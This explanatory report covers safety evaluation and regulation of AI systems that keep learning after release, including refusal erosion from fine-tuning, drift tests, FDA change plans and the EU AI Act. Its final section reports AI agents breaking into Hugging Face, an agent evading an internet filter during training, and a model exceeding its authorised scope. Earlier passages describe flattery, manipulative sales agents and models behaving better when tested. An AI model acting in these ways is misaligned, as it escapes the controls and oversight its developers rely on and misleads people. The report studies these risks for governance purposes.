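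Retesting a casting model takes minutes once the labels exist. A chatbot is much harder to retest because it can do thousands of things, and people have to look for faults that automatic tests don't cover. The concern in the Oxford Martin essay that evaluations go out of date is most serious for systems like this, if a seemingly harmless update can change them a lot.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

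Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with crimes or violence. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could compromise this safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could also weaken it. Researchers have since measured the damage over several rounds of training and tried to prevent it.

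Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three small language models on four harmless subjects in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They also tried several remedies. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

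| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Adapters that use different directions for each task | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

In a preliminary experiment, the unmodified Qwen2.5 and Llama models had failed on only 2.1% and 3.2% of such requests. Elastic weight consolidation barely helped Llama, probably because it protects the weights that matter for earlier tasks, and refusing harmful requests wasn't one of those tasks.

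The most successful method, selection by gradient, leaves out the training examples that pull hardest on the weights. For each example, the program calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and combines the slopes into one number:

*G* = √( slope<sub>1</sub>² + slope<sub>2</sub>² + … )

If the slopes on two weights were 3 and 4, *G* would be 5. The program first discards examples with an unusually high or low loss. It then keeps the remaining examples whose *G* is closest to the median, up to a fifth of the batch.

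High-gradient examples often have one-word answers where the model would normally write a paragraph. Bach and colleagues suspect that such examples push the model back towards its state before safety training, though their direct evidence is modest. Limiting the size of each training step alone left the failure rate on Qwen2.5 at 31.2%, so the choice of examples seems to matter.

Selection by gradient needs no collection of safe examples, and average accuracy on the new subjects was about the same or better. But it took 51% more computation, and the results varied a lot. Llama's 18.3% has a standard deviation of 17.3 points across stages and runs. On a more varied set of attacks, Llama's failure rate was 5.0%, compared with 27.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

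### Constraining weights and activations together

Another remedy acts on the inside of the model. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a layer's output depends on its weights *W* and on its input *h*, which comes from earlier layers. Leaving out smaller terms, the product *Wh* changes by

*W*<sub>0</sub> Δ*h* + Δ*W* *h*<sub>0</sub>

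where *W*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>0</sub> are the original values. If *W* is 2 and *h* is 3, the product is 6. It rises to 8 if earlier layers raise *h* to 4, even though this layer's weight hasn't changed. It rises to 9 if *W* becomes 3 and *h* stays the same. Limiting only one of the two therefore leaves a way for refusals to change.

To limit the weights, the program records the inputs *X* that certain layers receive while the original model refuses harmful prompts. During fine-tuning it permits only changes for which Δ*W* *X* is close to zero, so these layers should respond to such inputs as before. To limit the activations (the numbers that pass between layers), it adds a penalty to the loss:

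*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + *λ* *L*<sub>safety</sub>

*L*<sub>safety</sub> is the average squared change in a set of internal features linked to refusal. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, finds these features by breaking activations down into simpler parts.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models with seven to nine billion weights on harmless tasks: judging the tone of film reviews, sorting news stories and solving mathematics problems. Without the constraints, a classifier judged 42–66% of the fine-tuned models' replies to harmful prompts unsafe. With both constraints, the share was 10–11% for three of the models and 24% for Mistral-7B, while average accuracy on the tasks changed by less than a percentage point. Either constraint alone also gave substantial protection, but less than the two together.

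The combination also helped when the training data contained harmful examples. With 5% harmful data, the unsafe share for one Llama model was 10.5%, compared with 72.7% without the constraints. With 50% harmful data, it was 30.8% versus 82.0%. However, a high learning rate raised the unsafe share to about 68%, so whoever chooses the hyperparameters can undo much of the benefit.

Both remedies are worth using, but neither makes retesting unnecessary. A chatbot that gives harmful answers to one harmful request in ten is far from safe, and the tests used small models and fairly blunt requests. Peng and colleagues' method also requires harmful prompts and access to the model's internals, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

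Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of input-output testing of a fixed model can guarantee how it will behave after an update. They do not claim that extreme fragility is common in ordinary training.

### How large a change can a test detect?

A team that retests after every update has to distinguish real changes from noise. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and the programs that judge the answers make mistakes. Reliably detecting a rise in the share of harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version, according to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

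In a test published in October 2026, Kaplan treats testing a changing model like calibrating a laboratory scale. Thirty questions test whether a model would turn down resources or powers that its task doesn't require, another 30 test whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 test whether it refuses harmful requests. Each of the first 60 questions comes in six wordings. Another language model classifies the answers.

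Each model answers every question twice. Nothing changes between the two rounds, so any difference in the results is noise. On the questions about resources and powers, which Kaplan calls self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about three percentage points. A team that tested each version only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of its update.

Most of the variability came from the models. Classifier errors accounted for only 2–16% of it, and the classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it judged the same answers again. Adding questions would therefore improve the test more than using a better classifier would.

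The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

For Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, this was about three points on self-interest. It was 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning switched off, and about 8 to 11 for Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, partly because each of those questions had only one wording. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

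When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change the test could have missed. This is much more useful than reporting only that the model passed.

### A change that appears only without reasoning

To check whether the test detects real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that gave subtly harmful advice. The table shows how many percentage points each model's rate of desirable answers on self-interest fell below that of a copy trained only on correct advice.

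| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

Trained on 75% harmful advice, Qwen seemed almost unaffected as long as it reasoned first. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same model did 30 points worse. Its internal activations had also moved about 70% of the way towards those of the fully harmful version. So the training had changed the model, but the change hardly showed in its usual answers.

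Even 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the effect at this dose. It isn't clear why, but the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the original safety training another chance to influence the answer. The model did not seem to be hiding harmful reasoning behind good answers, since its reasoning was about as acceptable as its replies.

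This matters because companies often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money. A model that passes a safety test with reasoning on could behave much worse in a cheaper product. Kaplan's advice to test with reasoning on and off is easy to follow and seems clearly right.

Training on the correct medical advice also lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests, by 19 points in Llama and 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the unmodified models. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they are consistent with the other evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals.

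The study covers two small models and changes that Kaplan caused on purpose. Its questions look like test questions, so a model that deliberately behaved better in tests could go undetected. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, but did not test a model that was trying to hide a change.

### Counting changed decisions

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler statistic for comparing two versions of a system:

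*D* = Pr[ *g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) ]

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is what the system does with it, such as answer it, refuse it or pass it to a person. If two versions of a chatbot handle 40 of 1,000 test requests differently, *D* is 4%. *D* can reveal changes that an average doesn't show. If the new version answers 20 requests that the old one refused, and refuses 20 that the old one answered, the refusal rate stays the same, but someone should look at all 40.

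A chatbot that answers with some randomness will also give different results between runs of the same version. Kaplan cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent results 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The team should therefore first measure *D* between two runs of the old version. Abbas and colleagues point out that *D* misses a change in what an answer says if the system still answers. A chatbot could start giving dangerous medical advice while *D* stayed at zero.

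*D* is more informative for the casting model, which gives only two verdicts. When two versions disagree, exactly one is right, so accuracy can't change by more than *D*. Suppose both versions judge a day's 10,000 castings and disagree on 300. The inspector can label those 300 in two and a half hours, without looking at the other 9,700. If the new version is right on 180 and the old one on 120, accuracy on that day's castings has risen by 0.6 percentage points.

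That doesn't show how accurate either version is, because both may make the same mistakes. A *D* of 3% also isn't necessarily small. Only 2% of castings are defective, so 300 disagreements could include every defect the old version caught.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the release gate accepts any version that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the current one. A manager might reasonably accept that loss in return for a faster model. But if every update loses the full point, ten updates can each pass the gate and together lower accuracy from 92% to 82%.

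Chance can also let bad updates through. If a test wrongly passes a harmful update 5% of the time, and developers submit 20 harmful updates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

provided the test's mistakes are independent. A program that produced one such candidate every night would reach that point in under three weeks.

In drug trials, statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. One company shows that its drug is not much worse than the standard treatment, and the drug becomes the new standard. The next company does the same against that new standard, and after several rounds the accepted treatment may be little better than no treatment.

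Feng, Emerson and Simon applied this idea to medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). In their simulations, simple approval rules without a guaranteed error rate regularly let performance deteriorate. They designed two stricter policies, one to limit the number of bad approvals and the other to limit their share. Both did this while still approving most useful updates.

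The policies combine several remedies. One is to compare a new version with earlier approved versions as well as the current one. If the casting model always had to stay within one point of the original, its accuracy could fall below 91% only through an error in the test. Another, called alpha-investing, gives the approval process a limited budget for mistakes. Each test uses part of the budget, and a successful test restores some of it. The policies also allow accumulating data to be examined at planned points without raising the overall risk of error.

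In a simpler version of the budget, the factory could keep the total risk of approving any of 20 harmful updates below 5% by allowing each test a risk of 0.25%. Each test would then need roughly twice as many labelled castings as a test with a 5% risk to have the same chance of approving an equally good version.

Comparing each new version with the original takes more labelled castings over time, because later versions disagree with it more often. If two equally good versions disagree on 3% of castings, a test with a 5% error risk and an 80% chance of approval needs about 1,900 labelled castings to show that the new one is at most one percentage point worse. If they disagree on 12%, it needs about 7,400.

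The guarantees in the 2021 study apply when the population and the source of data stay constant. A new camera or a stricter customer breaks that condition. The original version may no longer be a sensible standard, and someone has to choose a new standard. Although an automatic policy can count its errors, it can't determine how much accuracy the factory may trade for speed.

### Testing where learning could lead

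A release gate needs distinct versions to test. If a general-purpose assistant learned separately from each of a million users, it could turn into a million different systems within a day, and nobody could retest them all. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing trajectories, or how a system's abilities and tendencies change as it learns.

Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system through long, controlled interactions. Some interactions would imitate ordinary use, while others would try to corrupt the system. At intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off and measure what the system can do and how it tends to behave. Switching learning off also keeps the system from learning from the tests, which was a problem with the invented assistant CodeBot. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop, and how easily.

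The evaluators would then train a second program, a monitor, on these records. After a system's release, the monitor would use the system's current state and recent experiences to forecast its later behaviour, with an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. If the monitor predicted that a coding assistant would soon start helping with malware, the developer could pause the assistant's learning or restore an earlier version before that happened.

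The proposal faces two obstacles also found in other changing systems, such as the weather. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails. If a difference of 0.1% between two copies doubled with every session, it would exceed 100% after ten sessions. Forecasting far ahead would require the monitor to measure the starting point with impossible precision.

The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors. Suppose a casting model learns partly from its own verdicts. It might end up passing nearly every scratch if the inspector's first corrections concern harmless ones, or rejecting nearly every scratch if they concern serious ones. Evaluators who tested only the sequence that starts with harmless scratches would miss the second pattern. No number of successful tests can rule out such a problem, though one example is enough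 to prove it exists.

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that every general-purpose learner might have these problems, but argue that nobody can know without evidence. Evaluators can start collecting it now, they say, from systems that learn through context and memory. Developers could then choose designs that are easier to forecast. For example, if each update halved the difference between two copies instead of doubling it, small differences would become negligible.

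Pacchiardi and colleagues do not think output filters are enough. They agree that filters can catch plainly harmful answers, but expect them to miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late. They also argue that current methods of exploring possible behaviour, such as attacking and fine-tuning models, ignore information about how each system will be used. They accept that complete testing is already impossible because users build so many different agents from each model, but note that those agents also learn in context, so trajectory tests would help there too.

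Their case for studying trajectories is strong, but we don't yet know whether useful forecasts are possible. In Kaplan's results, Qwen's answers with reasoning on barely changed until harmful advice made up 90% of its training data, so a monitor that extrapolated from those answers would probably have predicted no problem. The answers without reasoning changed much more steadily and would have been a better basis for a forecast.

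### Values, shared memories and possible benefits

Continual learning could change what a system tries to achieve as well as what it refuses. Developers can choose the tasks on which they train a model before release, but a system that keeps learning on the job learns from whatever is rewarded there. A person who bills by the hour may gradually become less honest about their hours, and an AI sales agent that learns from completed sales could similarly become manipulative. Training on user ratings helped make one version of GPT-4o flatter people, although OpenAI did that training before release.

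A system might also change its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term value systematisation for coming to treat existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. An agent that dislikes cruelty to people and pets might conclude that all suffering is bad. It could then come to care about farm animals, which many people would welcome, or, in an extreme case, to favour ending all life. An ordinary chatbot loses such conclusions when the conversation ends, but an agent with lasting memory could act on them for months.

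Researchers disagree about how likely this is. An agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. But complicated work often involves questioning smaller goals along the way, and the agent might come to question larger ones too.

If many copies of an agent share a memory, a change in one could spread to the rest. Alex Mallen has argued that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because an agent with that desire has a reason to pass it on. Early signs of something similar have appeared without shared memory. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that encouraged users to post prompts that other people could use to call up the same persona.

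Safeguards applied before release would also become less effective. Evaluators can invent a memory for an agent, but would struggle to reproduce months of connected experience. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from pretraining data, but an agent that keeps learning could acquire the same knowledge later. A malicious user could supply it in small pieces that each look harmless.

These arguments are mostly about systems that don't exist yet, and the danger depends heavily on how those systems learn. It is greatest for agents that can change their weights without limit, because weight changes are harder for people to inspect or undo than changes to written notes. A company might reasonably keep such agents for internal research and release only copies with fixed weights.

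Continual learning could also make some safety work easier. Developers could add a little training in good conduct before each daily release to correct bad tendencies before they grow. An agent that remembers its commitments could make agreements that people can hold it to. The notes it chooses to write might also reveal more about its aims than its polished answers do, though an agent that knows people read its notes could learn to keep them innocuous. Another drawback is that readable notes are easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it has learned without access to its own weights.

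## Rules for AI systems that change after approval

The casting factory can decide when a new version of its model is good enough. A company that sells software for reading X-rays usually needs official approval, which covers the version it submitted. If it had to apply again after every improvement, it might improve the software once a year or not at all. The United States and the European Union address this problem in similar ways. The company describes future changes in advance, and reviewers assess that plan along with the product.

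### Change plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed this approach in a discussion paper in April 2019. The FDA wrote that the AI software it had approved until then was typically "locked", so the same input always gave the same result. It proposed that companies state what they expected to change and how they would control the changes. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, which King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) describes as largely consistent with the draft. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

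Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. Its plan would have three parts:

1. The planned changes. The company might say that it will retrain the model every month on new X-rays, to catch more collapsed lungs, without changing what the software is for. It also says whether updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same version.
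2. The method for making and testing each change. This covers where the new X-rays come from, how the company keeps training and test patients apart, what scores a new version must reach, and how hospitals will receive it.
3. The likely impact. The company sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, and how its tests keep the risks under control.

Suppose the plan requires each new version to catch at least 90% of 500 confirmed collapsed lungs, with separate results for each type of scanner. If a version passes, the company can release it without applying again, but it can't lower the pass mark for a version that fails. The separate results are less reliable than the total because each covers fewer cases. If 50 of the 500 cases come from one type of scanner, a version that really catches 90% could easily score from 82% to 98% on them.

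The company needs a new submission to make a significant change outside the plan, such as also detecting pneumonia, and generally to change the plan itself. To guard against bio-creep, the law requires a competitor that seeks approval by comparing its device with this one to use the version that the FDA reviewed, not a later version updated under the plan.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in July 2025, but it doesn't record how many of the devices learn continuously. Counting the devices with approved change plans would overstate that number, because a device with such a plan may only get occasional tested updates.

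### Systems that keep learning under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), these include medical software that an outside body must check before sale. Before a high-risk system is sold, the company that develops it, which the Act calls the provider, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the conformity assessment must have covered these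 changes.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible, where biased outputs could influence later inputs. The X-ray software could create such a loop if radiologists looked less carefully at unflagged images, because any collapsed lungs they missed would enter the training data as healthy. A random sample helps here, as it does in the factory, provided that radiologists read it without knowing the software's output.

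A new X-ray machine can also change a model's inputs, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) mentions, but that is ordinary data drift. A provider could cover this drift in the change plan by listing the machines it will test new versions on.

None of these high-risk requirements apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Until then, only the EU's medical-device law governs changes to the X-ray software.

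Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to release systems before then and avoid significant design changes later. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Omnibus left Article 43(4) unchanged, but the Article 15 duty on feedback loops may still change for medical devices. A new Article 2(13) lets the European Commission limit some requirements, including those in Article 15, where another safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

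### Monthly retraining

In both the US and the EU, the company should be able to retrain the X-ray model monthly without a new review each time. The intended purpose stays the same, the company can describe the new data in advance, and each version exists long enough for somebody to test it.

What counts as a routine change is still open to dispute. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a company that retrains a recruitment system on the latest year of applications. The data are of the same kind, but the differences in accuracy between demographic groups may change. The company could also lower the shortlist cut-off through the normal settings menu, which changes the risk without changing any code or training data. Neither case has a clear answer in the Act, and the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines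 in June 2026.

A provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing a wide range of future changes in its first assessment. This avoids later assessments but makes the first one longer. A reviewer should be wary of a very broad plan, because a promise to retrain on "relevant data" would permit almost anything.

An update can follow its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System C uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The provider of System A retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. But System C was built around the old scores. If the update lowers a patient's score from 30% to 18%, and System C counts anyone below 20% as low-risk, it will now alert a nurse only after a larger change in her heart rate, although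 neither her condition nor System C has changed.

Testing System A alone would not reveal this problem. The hospital would have to test the whole chain after each update, and the Act has few rules on how companies should tell one another about updates. As a simple first step, System A's provider could send the hospital the old and new scores for the same patients before the update.

Many small updates could also add up to a large change. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require periodic checks of whether minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the report's series, and they would benefit from the light treatment the report recommends for routine updates. For medical software, the periodic check seems worth the added burden, since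 the provider would already have the monthly test results.

### Updating after every patient

Neither regime outright bans a model that adjusts its weights after every patient. CERRE says that changes from online learning may fall under the exception in Article 43(4) if they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The difficulty is setting limits that meaningfully constrain those changes.

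A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would produce 36,500 versions a year of a model that updates after each one. Testing every version on 5,000 stored X-rays, at a twentieth of a second per image, would take about seven hours of computing a day, which is feasible. But reusing the same X-rays to choose every version would gradually inflate the scores, and new test images need confirmed diagnoses, which may arrive days after the model has learned from the patient's X-ray.

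The task is much easier if only a small part of the system can change. Suppose the weights stay fixed, and the software can only move the score at which it flags an X-ray, from 0.30 to 0.50. The company can test all 21 settings in steps of 0.01 before release and show reviewers the worst result. It can't do the same for a network with ten million adjustable weights. The change plan for the X-ray threshold could be precise, but a plan for the network would mostly describe how it learns, without showing how it might behave after it changes.

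For the full network, it is more practical to keep the model in use fixed while a separate copy learns from every patient, and to release that copy once a month after testing. Updates arrive more slowly this way, but few hospitals need a model that changes from one patient to the next.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

If a hospital, rather than the original company, substantially modifies the X-ray system, Article 25(1)(b) makes the hospital the provider, and it must carry out a new assessment. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original company must then give the hospital documentation, information about known weaknesses and enough technical access to test the system.

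Under Article 25(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a chatbot system and uses it to rank job applicants. The new purpose alone makes the system high-risk. The Act is less clear about a personnel officer who only asks a general chatbot to summarise a CV.

A different test applies to general-purpose models themselves, such as the language model behind a chatbot. CERRE explains that, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies a model counts as its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

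For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the threshold would be 10<sup>24</sup>. A company that spent 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a month on updates would need 10,000 months, or more than 800 years, to reach it, even if all its updates counted together. The threshold may help identify companies that largely rebuild a model, but it is a poor measure of safety. In Qi and colleagues' study, further training on ten examples, which takes almost no computation, could undo a chatbot's safety training.

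### Will rules written for fixed models fail?

Reviewers can compare a change to a medical device against the device's defined purpose, but a general-purpose assistant has no such baseline. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, that continual learning could undermine several kinds of regulation for this reason.

Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, select the models they cover by the computation used in training. If a model gains abilities from its users after release, the original amount of computation becomes a poorer guide to what it can do. California's law partly addresses this by counting the developer's later fine-tuning towards the threshold, but that does not help if a million customers each change their own copy a little.

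Audits would have a similar weakness. An auditor might find that a model gives little help with biological weapons, but a pharmaceutical company's later use of the model might slowly add the missing knowledge. Wilf-Townsend also doubts that regulators could solve the problem by supervising companies instead of models, because supervising a developer's conduct before release has less effect if the important changes happen afterwards.

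Liability is the hardest part. In his example, a developer makes a model that doesn't discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be unable to detect it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model.

For high-risk uses, which include pricing life and health insurance, the EU's rules suggest a partial answer. A software company that sells a product meant to learn from agents has to plan for that learning and reduce harmful feedback loops. It seems fair to hold the company responsible for changes that its design makes likely. But if an agent deliberately trains the product to discriminate, Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding the agent responsible.

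He acknowledges that all this is speculative, because continual learning may never arrive or may amount to little more than better memory. Oversight also depends on where the changed models run. A developer can inspect copies or switch off their learning if it hosts them, but not if they run on customers' own computers. He warns that continuous monitoring could raise serious privacy concerns, since inspecting each copy would reveal a great deal about its user.

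### Drift limits, logs, separate parts and continuous certification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose essay introduced the invented assistant CodeBot, offers four possible responses and admits that none is fully developed.

One option is a drift limit, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Crossing the limit would trigger a new evaluation. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate, but a small change in the weights can have a large effect on refusals. Measuring behaviour is more informative but requires far more testing, because detecting a small change can take thousands of answers from each version. A drift limit suits the X-ray model better, because the provider can count changed verdicts on stored images. But too strict a limit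 would prevent the model from adapting to a new scanner.

Developers could also keep detailed logs of what a model learned during use. Storage would rarely be an obstacle, since at two kilobytes per request, a log for Cursor's Tab model would have grown by about 800 gigabytes a day in 2025. But the log would contain customers' code or, in a hospital, patients' medical records, and some of these people might later ask the company to delete their data. Investigators would also find it hard to tell which of several million entries caused a fault, unless they could retrain the model without the suspect ones. Logs still seem worth keeping for high-risk systems, because without them it may be impossible to determine who is liable.

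The essay's third proposal is to separate the stable parts of a model, which would hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. A frozen image encoder with a small adjustable classifier already works like this. Nobody yet knows how to confine a chatbot's safety behaviour to one part of the model. Freezing some layers isn't enough, because their inputs from other layers can still change. A separate, frozen program that checks the chatbot's answers avoids this problem, although it may miss new kinds of harm.

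Continuous certification, the most demanding proposal, would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring and give regulators a live view of the model's behaviour. Regulators would need the staff to investigate alarms, many of them false, and companies would have to share trade secrets and information about users. If a regulator withdrew a certificate mid-shift, the hospital would need an older version of the model or enough radiologists to take over. The model would also have to stop learning during each test, as in Pacchiardi and colleagues' proposal.

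The essay presents looking inside the model as a more promising approach. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, a program could check whether those features still work after each batch of updates. That could take less work than testing thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before it affects any answers. But current methods mostly describe a fixed model, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls tracking such features as a model learns a research gap.

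The essay's most practical proposal is that evaluators state how long their results remain valid. Evaluators could do this today by writing that a result applies to one version, with particular tools and settings, and expires when any of them changes.

### Developers' own decisions to pause

AI companies also set rules for themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's safety practices align with California's law and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework draws on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing the most serious risks.

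Those practices were tested in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until August 28.

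A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

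These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a costly delay. They are weaker evidence that voluntary rules work, because OpenAI acted after its agents had got out, and the company decides when to resume. Companies can also change their rules. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

OpenAI proposed in September that safety cases should precede further frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which would move the check earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

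A case for a training run has to be different, because the finished model does not exist yet. Engineers might claim that agents in the run can't affect outside computers, because the network blocks all outgoing traffic and a monitor stops the run within a minute of any attempt to get through. They would support the claim about the network by trying to break out, and the claim about the monitor by running drills. The incident of September 20 would have refuted the claim about the network. A reviewer could have asked beforehand whether anyone had tested the network block against an agent as capable as the one in training.

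If a model learned from its users, a safety case based on tests of its behaviour would be harder to maintain. A safety case based on controls outside the model, such as blocking network access, could last longer, but only until the model learned enough to defeat them.
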